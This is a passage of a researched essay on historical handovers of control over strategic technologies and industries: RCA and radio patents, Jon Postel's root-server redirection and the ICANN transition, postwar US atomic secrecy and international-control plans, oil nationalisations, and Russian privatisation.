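By this count, eight independent holders became two. A manufacturer who wanted to use the partners' inventions now depended on a single group, although the partners remained separate companies and the inventor Lee de Forest kept a limited right to sell three-element tubes to amateurs. The government offered its own patents to any American company that would share patents in return, but RCA refused.

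Concentrating patent ownership did not reduce the production of tubes, because before the war several owners could each stop the others from making good ones. The 1920 agreement let General Electric make tubes for the public but let RCA decide who could buy them. RCA refused to sell tubes to rival ship-radio operators, and sold them to shipowners only if they also took its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young that a few people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly of radio equipment. Without the charter, Hooper could do little except try to persuade RCA or threaten to withdraw the Navy's cooperation.

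RCA relaxed its policy on ships in 1922, just as broadcasting created a demand for radio receivers that RCA could not meet. Americans bought 100,000 receivers that year and 550,000 the next, many from unlicensed companies. RCA sued some of these companies.

Control of radio might have become concentrated even without the Navy. A chronology from The College of New Jersey shows that in June 1915, American Marconi's general manager proposed a joint monopoly to General Electric. The clearest effect of the Navy's intervention was to replace the monopoly's British owners with American ones.

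In 1930, the Justice Department brought antitrust charges that led RCA to separate from General Electric and Westinghouse, as the design museum Cooper Hewitt notes. Under a November 1932 consent decree, both companies gave up their RCA shares and their seats on its board. The patent agreements also became non-exclusive, so each company could license its own patents to others.

The decree undid the common ownership but left much of the patent pool in place. RCA could still offer manufacturers a package that included its former partners' patents, so it remained the usual place to get a licence. RCA, which the Navy had helped to create, also stayed under American control.

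### Jon Postel and the Internet's root

The Internet's naming system converts names such as example.org into the numbers that computers use to find each other. The root zone, a short file at the top of this system, lists domains such as .com and .org and the computers responsible for each. In 1998, thirteen root servers had copies of this file. Whoever controls the file can decide which of these domains exist for most Internet users.

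The company Network Solutions edited the file under an agreement with the U.S. government, and the other root servers copied it from the company's main server. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had long decided what should go in it. He worked under a government research contract, but he had authority mostly because other engineers trusted him. Nobody had clearly settled who had the final say.

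On 28 January 1998, Postel emailed the operators of eight root servers and asked them to copy the file from his computer instead. All eight agreed. The other five servers, run by Network Solutions and U.S. government agencies, kept using the old source. Postel's file had the same contents, so users noticed nothing. But if he had added a new domain, it would have worked on only those eight servers.

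Ira Magaziner, President Bill Clinton's adviser on Internet policy, told Postel to reverse the change, and Postel did so within about a week. He called the change a test, while others saw it as a demonstration that the engineers could take control. He had most of the servers but no legal right to redirect them, and both he and his university depended on government contracts.

Two days after Postel's email, the Commerce Department published a plan, already in preparation, to hand the naming system to a private nonprofit. The nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), was formed in September. In October, the department amended its agreement with Network Solutions to require written government approval for any change to the root. This gave the government an explicit veto, whereas its authority before January had been vague.

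### The handover of 2016

The department planned to give up its role by the end of September 2000, but it renewed its agreements with ICANN for another 16 years. Its approval of changes to the root was usually routine, but its position gave it influence over larger decisions. In 2005, for example, after receiving thousands of complaints, the department asked ICANN to delay approval of .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN did not approve the domain until 2011.

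Other governments had long objected to the special role of the United States, and they objected more strongly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014, the department announced that it would hand over its role if Internet companies, engineers, users and governments could agree on a plan. It would not accept a plan that gave the role to another government or an intergovernmental organisation.

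These groups negotiated for two years, and many of them wanted more power over ICANN before the department left. They had the most leverage while the department still held the contract, because it would not give it up without their support. The negotiations gave five groups, which represent domain registries and other businesses, network operators, ordinary users and governments, a formal role in supervising ICANN. If four of the five agree, they can remove its entire board. They can also reject its budget.

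Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans opposed the handover, and four states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to intervene, and the government's contract with ICANN expired at the end of September 2016.

In January 1998, one engineer could redirect most of the root servers by email, and the White House could make him reverse the change. Since 2016, changes to the root zone file have gone through ICANN and then Verisign, which bought Network Solutions and still publishes the file. Independent organisations run most of the root servers and could refuse to use a file they considered illegitimate. No government alone can veto routine changes. But ICANN and Verisign are American and must obey American courts, so the United States still has more potential influence than other countries.

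### Operators, terms and end dates

| | Telephones | Radio | Internet names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the network under state control | The companies' own managers | The Navy | ICANN and Network Solutions, later Verisign |
| Who wrote the terms of the handover | Congress, after lobbying by the companies | Mainly General Electric, with Navy officers | The Internet groups, within limits that the Commerce Department set |
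| When state control had to end | On ratification of a peace treaty | After the war | By 2000, according to the original plan |
| When it ended | July 1919 | March 1920 | September 2016 |
| Who could block decisions afterwards | Federal and state regulators, and AT&T | RCA and its partners | ICANN, the five groups, Verisign and the root server operators |

Running a network helped the operators keep their place when the state left. AT&T's managers had kept running the telephones, so no one else had learned to do it and could compete with them for control. ICANN and Verisign also kept doing the same work after 2016. But the Navy, which ran radio for almost three years, could not keep control of it without a law from Congress. It did keep the shore stations it had bought, and Congress let it carry commercial messages where private service was inadequate.

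The terms of the handover had a more lasting effect on who could block decisions. In radio, Daniels's hesitation left General Electric free to form RCA without a duty to license patents, and by the time Hooper objected, the government had already given its support. The Internet groups got their powers over ICANN written into its rules before the government left. Congress returned the telephone lines without providing for the restoration of the competition that had disappeared under Burleson, and then made further mergers easier.

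The original limits on government control were not enough to end it on time. The Senate never ratified the Treaty of Versailles, so the telephone takeover could have lasted well beyond 1919 if Congress had not passed a second law. The 2000 target for the Internet had no legal force, and the department could keep renewing its agreements.

A firm deadline can make lawmakers act, but it does not ensure good terms. The government had also taken over the railways during the war, and the law limited its control to 21 months after the peace. The companies were not eager to get them back, because the government had been generous with rates. Wilson announced that he would return the railways on 1 March 1920, and Congress settled the terms in time, including a guaranteed return for the companies for two years.

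The default outcome if nobody acts can matter more than the date. In 1919, opponents of government control of the telephones had to get a new law through Congress to end it. The government's contract for the Internet's root, by contrast, was due to expire in 2016, so supporters of government control needed Congress to act. Congress had barred the Commerce Department from spending money on the handover, but that ban expired on the same day as the contract, and Cruz and his allies failed to extend it.

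## Secrecy and state monopoly after the atomic bomb

The U.S. government gave back the telephone lines after a year, but it made its control of the atomic bomb permanent. In the four years after August 1945, the bomb passed from the Army to a civilian commission, and Congress excluded the British, who had helped develop it. American officials offered to place atomic energy under an international body, but the negotiations failed. Soviet spies had meanwhile copied much of the design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

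### Who controlled the bomb in August 1945

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the U.S. Army program that built the bomb. Contractors did most of the work. The chemical company Du Pont operated the reactors at Hanford that made plutonium, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the weapons.

President Harry Truman had authority over the bomb's use but did not approve each attack separately. An order of 25 July 1945 told the air force to drop the first bomb and then others as they became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki on 9 August needed no new decision from him. The next day he forbade further atomic attacks without his express permission. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) challenges the usual account of what Truman had decided. Will Thomas, who interviewed Wellerstein about the book, writes that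 the events of that August surprised Truman, gave him a deep aversion to atomic weapons and led him to insist on presidential control.

Britain also had a formal say in the bomb's use. In 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945. But the United States controlled all the bombs and factories. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes Britain as a junior partner. It adds that most policymakers, including Truman, did not know about an important wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to cooperate on atomic development, and that Truman ignored it when he found out.

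### From the Army to a civilian commission

In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced an Army-backed bill to put atomic energy under a part-time commission that could include serving officers. Groves testified for it, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime science. Most rank-and-file atomic scientists opposed it because they feared permanent military control.

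The bill stalled in the Senate, where Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that called for a full-time civilian commission. In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and senators added stricter secrecy and a military role to McMahon's bill. The House passed it 265 to 79, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

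The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. On 1 January 1947, the Commission took over the Army's bombs, factories, patents and technical information, with David Lilienthal as its first chairman. The Act let it continue the Army's contracts and keep employing people the Army had already cleared, so most of those who knew how to make bombs stayed in their jobs.

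Many more people now had a right to know about the atomic program. The Commission had to keep a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed", and no more than five of the nine from either chamber could belong to the same party. A committee of nine civilians advised on scientific questions. Officers on a separate liaison committee could object to the Commission's military decisions. If the secretary of war or the navy agreed with them, he could take the dispute to the president. The Commission could make weapons only with the president's consent, given at least once a year.

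### State ownership and legal secrecy

The same Act made all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, the Commission's property. The Commission could let a laboratory hold some of it, but nobody else could own any. The Commission was also the only permitted owner of any plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who wanted to sell or export uranium ore after mining it needed a licence.

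Congress also ended patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material, and promised to compensate their owners. Only the state could own fissionable material, but lawmakers also wanted to prevent private concentration in the industry that depended on it. They told the Commission to refuse licences for civilian uses of atomic energy if granting them might encourage a monopoly.

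The Act's secrecy rules covered "restricted data", which meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. Data remained secret unless the Commission decided that publishing them was safe. The maximum penalty for passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States was death. According to a review in Physics World, Wellerstein points out in an earlier book, *Restricted Data* (2021), that the law could be read to mean that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", no matter who produces it. A scientist who had never worked for the government might therefore break the law by telling others about his own discovery.

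Secrecy weakened the oversight that Congress had just created. When members of the Joint Committee asked how many weapons the country had and where they were, Secretary of Defense George Marshall refused to tell them. They had a legal right to the answer, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *To the Grave*, but the country was at war and he thought even regulators with top-secret clearances should not have it.

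Secrecy also left people inside the government badly informed. In January 1946, military planners assumed they could use 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven. The president did not know the number either. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

### Who could order an attack

The Act let the president order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but it did not settle who could decide to use them, as *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb points out. Almost three years after Hiroshima, the government still had no stated policy. An article on CrimeReads suggests that Truman avoided the subject because he was determined never to use the bomb again.

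On 21 July 1948, a few weeks after the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal and other military leaders asked Truman to give the military custody of the atomic bomb. Truman refused. He did not regard the bomb as an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. That September, the policy paper NSC-30 confirmed that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons.

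Truman never let the military have more than nine complete weapons, which went to Guam starting in 1951, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* from The President and the Bomb. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the military nearly the whole stockpile. On his blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein writes that military custody grew through many small steps rather than a single decision. In one such step, Truman sent bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis with the idea that bombs could follow.

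Truman's rule reduced the number of people who could start an atomic attack. Under the July 1945 order, commanders could have kept dropping bombs as they arrived. After 10 August they needed his approval. The rule made an unauthorised attack less likely, but it also let one man order an attack without anyone else's consent. As long as the Commission had the bombs and the air force had the planes, officials in either organisation could have delayed an order they thought mad. They had no legal right to do so, and the Commission's officials could no longer do it once the military had custody of the bombs.

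### Britain builds its own bomb

Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme, then paused it during the war and sent its scientists to the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war, but the 1946 Act made that impossible. It barred the Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. It also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Canada, which had also contributed, lost access.

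In January 1947, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a few of his ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Britain had several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and could reconstruct much of the design from memory. Britain tested its first device in October 1952.

Britain still had two things the Americans wanted. One was its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, which alarmed members of Congress when they learned of it in 1947. The other was its share of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948, Britain gave up the right and agreed to let the United States take the Congo's ore for two years, in return for limited technical information. Much of that information never came, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

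Congress tried to keep control of the bomb in one country by excluding Britain, an ally, but this may have helped to create another independent nuclear power. Britain might have built its own bomb anyway, because its leaders revived the project after Hiroshima, a year before the Act. A partnership would at least have given them less reason to hurry. It might also have preserved Britain's right to object before the United States used the bomb.

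### Three plans for international control

In January 1946, the United Nations set up its own atomic energy commission, with 12 member states, to find a way to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and a group of experts under Lilienthal to prepare an American proposal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos, had the most influence on the experts.

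Their report, published in March, rejected a system that relied on inspectors alone, because a country with its own uranium mines and enrichment plants could cheat too easily. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still have power stations and do peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no single country would have all of them.

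The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on the hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by adding another form of the same element, which would make the fuel hard to use in a bomb. The report acknowledged that a country might reverse the process with great effort. Other scientists soon criticised its reliance on denaturing, and no reliable method ever emerged.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it considerably before he addressed the UN commission on 14 June. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own proposal.

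| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steps | Countries disclose information and hand over plants in stages | Countries submit to a survey of their uranium and other resources | Countries ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end | The United States eliminates them once no other country can build one | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
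| Who runs mines and dangerous plants | The international authority | The authority runs the dangerous plants, and private companies can mine and refine | National governments |
| What happens to violators | Other countries can respond, with plants of their own | Swift and certain punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto remains |

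Each side's plan required the other to give up its advantage first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium deposits while the United States was still making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped the process after the uranium survey and lost little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. In his comparison, Baruch wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

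Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The dispute was a commitment problem because neither side could bind itself to keep its part of the bargain after the other had gone first. Disarmament would not have made the two equal either, because the Americans would still have known how to make a bomb and the Soviet Union had never built one.

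Baruch nevertheless concentrated on the Security Council veto. Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this missed the point, because the only serious response to a great power breaking the treaty would be to threaten war, which no veto could prevent. At the end of December, the UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals with ten votes in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council, so they went no further.

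### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe study these negotiations for lessons about later technologies, including AI, for which some researchers now propose joint international projects. They conclude that the negotiations failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Their most hopeful lesson is that governments may seriously consider radical proposals when a technology seems dangerous enough.

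The Acheson–Lilienthal report seems to have been a sincere proposal. Baruch's proposal is weaker evidence for the lesson, because a government risks little by making an offer that the other side is almost certain to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Official support at that point is therefore weak evidence of what the United States would really have surrendered.

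In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, examined Joseph Stalin's cables from the talks. In November 1946, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. The inspection bodies would also have belonged to the Security Council system, where he had a veto.

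Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. His opinion carries weight because he took part in the talks, but a recollection from so long afterwards cannot prove what Stalin would have done if offered better terms.

Zaidi and Dafoe largely agree with the sceptics about 1946. They doubt that clearer policymaking or a better negotiator would have produced a treaty, and they look instead to larger departures from history, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries of equal strength. It is unclear whether the main obstacle was Stalin or inspection. A different Soviet leader might have valued the bomb less. But any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to drop their bombs, which would have worried any Soviet leader. Inspection is the more discouraging explanation for later agreements, because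 it doesn't depend on one dictator's character.

### What the spies gave the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. According to a Wilson Center article, the intelligence officers who handled such material did little more than pass it on. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, wrote many of the questions for the spies, and only he and a few colleagues could judge the answers.

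On 12 August 1945, the U.S. government itself released some information by publishing the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the cost and to mark the limits of what people could discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. For the second edition, Groves removed a passage about an unexpected problem with the Hanford reactors, but Soviet readers compared the editions and noticed the omission.

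The Soviet bomb tested on 29 August 1949 closely followed the American design. Kurchatov's team had a lighter design of its own, which it tested in 1951, but the copy was the safer choice for a first attempt. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that espionage saved two or three years. A 1951 report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had put the figure at 18 months or more.

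These estimates compare the real programme with a hypothetical one, and the Soviets needed more than a design. In 1946, Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. They were also short of ore. Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Kurchatov reportedly thought this alone had saved a year. If the ore shortage limited the programme's speed, better blueprints would have saved less time than the estimates suggest.

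Britain, like the Soviet Union, needed years of industrial work to turn what it knew into a weapon, even though its scientists had worked on the American bomb. It tested its first bomb more than five years after Attlee decided to build one. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme, though the comparison is rough because Britain spent far less.

### Why the United States didn't attack first

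A country with a temporary monopoly on a weapon has a reason to attack before its rival can copy it. Several American generals favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise close to pacifism, called for the United States to threaten one, but Truman's government did neither.

One reason was that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners didn't know where the Soviet atomic plants were. They expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe in a general war. The American public, tired of fighting, wanted its soldiers home.

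American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944, Bush and Conant warned that another country could catch up within about four years. But one later war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and Groves wrote in 1948 that Soviet industry could not come close to repeating the Manhattan Project. A government has less reason to attack a rival that it doesn't expect to catch up soon, so this mistake may have helped keep the peace.

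### How the leak differed from the planned transfers

Espionage and Soviet industry ended the American monopoly, which negotiators had failed to do. By 1949 two states had the bomb, though the United States still had most of the weapons. It had more than 100, and if the Soviet Union had had five, the sum of the two states' squared shares would have been at least 0.91, where 1 is a complete monopoly. But even a few bombs let the Soviet Union threaten an atomic attack without anyone's permission.

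The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have broadened control differently than espionage did. No state could have legally built a bomb alone, and many governments would have had a say in how an international authority ran its plants. When the Soviet government got the American design through spies, it didn't have to accept inspectors or limit its arsenal in return, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gained any right to block the other's decisions.

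The leak also did not broaden control inside the Soviet Union. Stalin personally determined atomic policy, and Lavrentiy Beria, his former secret police chief, supervised the project. The American handover to the Commission had at least given Congress a legal right to information, though officials did not always respect that right.

The United States could not take back the secrets the spies had stolen, so it tried to regain its lead with a hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable one in November 1955. Together, the two countries had more than 10,000 warheads by 1959.

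## Who gains when strategic industries change owners quickly

Transfers of whole industries are better evidence of how sudden transfers usually affect who holds power than atomic bombs are, because only a few countries have ever had the bomb. In the 1970s, the governments of most oil-exporting developing countries took over their oil from foreign companies. Between 1992 and 1996, Russia did the opposite, transferring much of its industry from the state to private owners. These are the best-measured sudden transfers of strategic assets, because researchers can use oil output, share prices and company accounts to compare dozens of countries or hundreds of firms.

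### How governments took over their oil

Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies known as the Seven Sisters, including the forerunners of ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP and Shell, dominated the oil industry in developing countries. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) describes how these companies kept most of the profit. They owned or controlled the local firms that produced the oil, and they controlled its shipping and sale. A local firm could sell its oil cheaply to another part of the same company, so that the profit appeared abroad.

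A government that seized its oil fields still needed a way to sell the oil. When Iran nationalised its industry in 1951, the big oil companies refused to handle Iranian oil and pumped more elsewhere. Iran's exports collapsed, and in 1953 a coup backed by the United States and Britain overthrew its prime minister. By the early 1970s, a boycott was much harder to organise, because demand had grown faster than new discoveries and the companies had little spare oil. Exporting countries had also begun to coordinate through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC).

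Mahdavi (2014) counts 45 oil nationalisations since the 1930s, most of them in the 1970s. Iraq nationalised its largest oil producer in 1972, and Venezuela took over its whole oil industry in 1976. Saudi Arabia took over Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, in stages, acquiring 25 percent in 1973, raising its share to 60 percent in 1974 and owning all of it by 1980.

By a common estimate, international companies had full access to about 85 percent of the world's oil reserves in 1970. National companies now hold about 90 percent, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* (2021). The two estimates define control differently, so the comparison is rough. Profits shifted faster than reserves. Andersen and Ross cite a calculation that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

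Control of oil became less concentrated worldwide when dozens of governments replaced a handful of companies, though OPEC members made some decisions together. Within many producing countries, control became more concentrated, because a foreign company could refuse a ruler's demands about output or investment, but a national company took orders from him.

### Oil and autocracy before and after

Many political scientists think oil money helps autocrats stay in power, because it lets them cut taxes and reward supporters. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this view in 2011 with data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they studied that relied heavily on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. They also found no harmful effect on democracy in statistical tests on a larger set of countries.

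Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and concluded that treating the long period as a whole hides a change within it. They count a country as a significant producer if its oil is worth at least $100 per person a year in 2007 prices. No country reached that level before 1918, and only four had reached it by 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also took most of the profit before the 1970s. If oil helps autocrats by raising government revenue, it should have had little effect until governments received the money.

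The table shows the annual chance that a country became a democracy.

| Period | Oil worth less than $100 per person | More than $100 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to a country's chance of becoming a democracy. If the later rates had applied in every year from 1981 to 2002, a country with little oil would have had a 56 percent chance of becoming one during that period. The chance would have been 29 percent for a country with more than $100 of oil per person and 15 percent for one with more than $500.

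Andersen and Ross also object to what Haber and Menaldo inferred from the 53 countries. Many of these countries became more democratic over time, but countries without oil did so faster. Harm from oil can therefore be missed unless oil producers are compared with other countries. Haber and Menaldo did compare oil producers with their neighbours in a separate test. When Andersen and Ross repeated that test and allowed oil's effect to change in 1980, the effect was more negative after that year in all four versions, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

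The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 4.5 percent of the variation in the scores of autocratic oil producers after 1984, so most of the variation must have other causes. Lall filled gaps in the data statistically and also found a negative effect that began only after the nationalisations.

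It is hard to tell how much of the effect came from nationalisation, because oil prices rose sharply at the same time. If a barrel brought a profit of $1 and the government's share rose from 50 to 98 percent, the government would get 98 cents instead of 50. If the profit also quadrupled, it would get $3.92, and most of the increase would depend on the higher price. Andersen and Ross use the same break year for every country instead of the date when each one nationalised, so their test cannot separate the two causes. They acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation was responsible.

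Later evidence suggests that revenue matters even when ownership stays the same. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked and found that 33 were more democratic ten years later. As output falls, an autocrat may keep the national oil company but lose the income that made it useful to him.

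### Did nationalisation keep rulers in power?

In *Power Grab*, a study of nationalisation, Mahdavi (2020) distinguishes state oil companies that run their own operations from those that leave the work to foreign firms. The first kind can set production levels and prices, while the second may give the government little more than legal title.

Mahdavi argues that rulers nationalise when they fear losing power. A secure ruler can leave the foreign companies in place and avoid a costly dispute, but an insecure one needs the money sooner. In the 1940s, news spread that some governments had won a larger share of oil revenue. According to Mahdavi, this led the weak Iranian regime to nationalise in 1951, while the stronger Saudi regime left its oil with private companies.

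Mahdavi tested whether nationalisation helped rulers by combining a dataset of national oil companies with records of government revenue, leaders' time in office and regime collapse. He found that nationalisation increased the state's share of resource revenue and made both leaders and regimes more likely to stay in power.

Insecure rulers should lose power more often than secure ones, so if they are also more likely to nationalise, a simple comparison could make nationalisation look less helpful than it was. But a ruler may also nationalise when prices are high or when he has enough competent engineers, and either could help him survive without nationalisation. Reviewers raised related objections in Texas National Security Review. Erika Weinthal suggested looking for other explanations of why regimes survived, and John Duffield wanted more attention to other reasons why some governments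 took over operations.

Iran is a difficult case for the theory that nationalisation helps rulers stay in power, because the Shah, Iran's monarch, took over the foreign oil companies' operations in 1973 but lost power in 1979. Mahdavi uses BP's internal revenue forecasts to estimate what Iran would have earned without the takeover, and examines whether the government's income first rose and then fell after 1976, when the companies retaliated by trying to stop Iran's national company from selling oil abroad. In Iraq, by contrast, the Ba'ath Party nationalised the oil industry four years after it seized power and ruled until the American invasion of 2003.

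### How Russia gave away its factories

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian state legally owned almost all of the country's industry, but factory directors made most decisions. The reformers under President Boris Yeltsin wanted private owners in place before the Communists could return to power. In October 1992, they began giving every citizen a voucher, about 148 million in all. People could exchange their vouchers for shares in a company, put them into an investment fund or sell them.

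Workers and managers got the first chance to buy. About three-quarters of firms chose a plan that let these insiders buy 51 percent of the voting shares for 1.7 times the company's book value. Book value didn't reflect most of the recent inflation, so the price was usually very low. Workers depended on the managers for their jobs and rarely voted against them, so in practice the managers kept control.

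The company then offered some of its other shares at a voucher auction. Managers who knew the date and place could gain by making sure that few other people did, because each voucher bought more shares when fewer were bid. If a factory offered 29,000 shares and people bid 10,000 vouchers, for example, each voucher would buy 2.9 shares. If the managers advertised the auction badly and people bid only 1,000 vouchers, each would buy 29.

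The natural gas company Gazprom shows how much insiders could receive. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, reports that Gazprom acquired 10 percent of its own shares in exchange for vouchers and later sold them at very low prices to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its top executives. Workers received another 15 percent. At the stock market price of October 1995, the two blocks together were worth more than $1 billion.

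### The auction of Yukos

The voucher programme ended in 1994, but the state still had large stakes in the oil and metal companies. By the next autumn, the government was short of money, and parliament had banned it from selling shares in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way around the ban. Businessmen would lend the government money and take shares as security. If the government didn't repay them by September 1996, they could sell the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit.

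In 1995, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's side won the right to lend the Russian government $159 million, with 45 percent of the oil company Yukos as security. The government didn't repay the loan, and his side bought the shares for about $160.1 million, only $1.1 million more than the loan. The lender kept 30 percent of that difference and the state got the rest, about $0.8 million, so the state received about $159.8 million in all.

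In October 1995, stock market investors valued the same stake at $290.5 million. Khodorkovsky's side therefore paid $130.7 million, or 45 percent, less than the market price. The next table compares five of the sales, using Treisman's figures.

| Company | Who gained the stake | Stake | State received | Market value in October 1995 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 45% | $160 million | $291 million | 45% |
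| Sibneft | Boris Berezovsky | 51% | $107 million | $128 million | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | Vladimir Potanin | 38% | $230 million | $264 million | 13% |
| LUKoil | Its own managers | 5% | $41 million | $383 million | 89% |
| Surgutneftegaz | Its own pension fund | 40% | $88 million | $288 million | 69% |

Many people blame this programme for creating Russia's oligarchs, the businessmen rich enough to influence national politics. Treisman accepts that the auctions looked corrupt but disputes much of the other criticism. The stakes were worth at most 10 percent of the Russian stock market. The discounts in the table add up to $185 million for the three oligarchs and $542 million for the Soviet-era managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz. Only eight of the 87 Russian billionaires in 2008 had taken part in the programme.

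Treisman also points out that the buyers took large risks. The Communist candidate seemed likely to win the 1996 presidential election and cancel the sales. The investor George Soros refused to help Berezovsky bid for Sibneft and called the shares worthless, according to an associate of Berezovsky. At market prices, a 45 percent stake in Yukos would have been worth $106 million at the end of 1999, less than Khodorkovsky's side had paid, and $14.8 billion four years later.

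Governments in other countries often sell state companies at a discount too, about 34 percent on average in two studies that Treisman cites. But they usually let more people bid. In Russia, the bankers who ran the auctions could disqualify their competitors. Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day. More than once, a disqualified bidder opened his envelope and showed an offer tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winning bid. Some of these bidders may not have had the money, but the government could have checked.

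### How few owners Russia ended up with

Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, measured the result using a World Bank project that identified who controlled about 1,700 large firms in 45 sectors in the summer of 2003. Researchers interviewed bankers and consultants and traced each chain of holding companies to its ultimate owners, finding 627 in total.

The 22 largest private Russian owners, some of them groups of partners, controlled firms with 42 percent of the sample's employees and 39 percent of its sales. The ten largest owned 60.2 percent of Russia's stock market, a higher share than in any other country with comparable data. The ten largest families owned less than 35 percent in every continental European country and less than 10 percent in the United States.

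These figures do not cover the entire economy. Braguinsky, in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, also objects that Guriev and Rachinsky studied only 22 groups, mostly at a single moment. That makes it hard to tell how people became oligarchs and how many tried and failed. Guriev and Rachinsky acknowledge that the list changed quickly. Of the seven or eight groups that dominated business under Yeltsin, two did not survive the 1998 financial crisis, and by 2004 two of the leaders were in exile and one was in prison.

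Whether control of Russian oil became more concentrated depends on the starting point. Under Soviet rule, the state owned practically the whole industry, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, was about 10,000. By 2001 it was 1,347, below the U.S. authorities' threshold for a highly concentrated market. Privatisation had increased the number of owners, but very few people ended up in control compared with the reformers' plan, which had given vouchers to the whole population.

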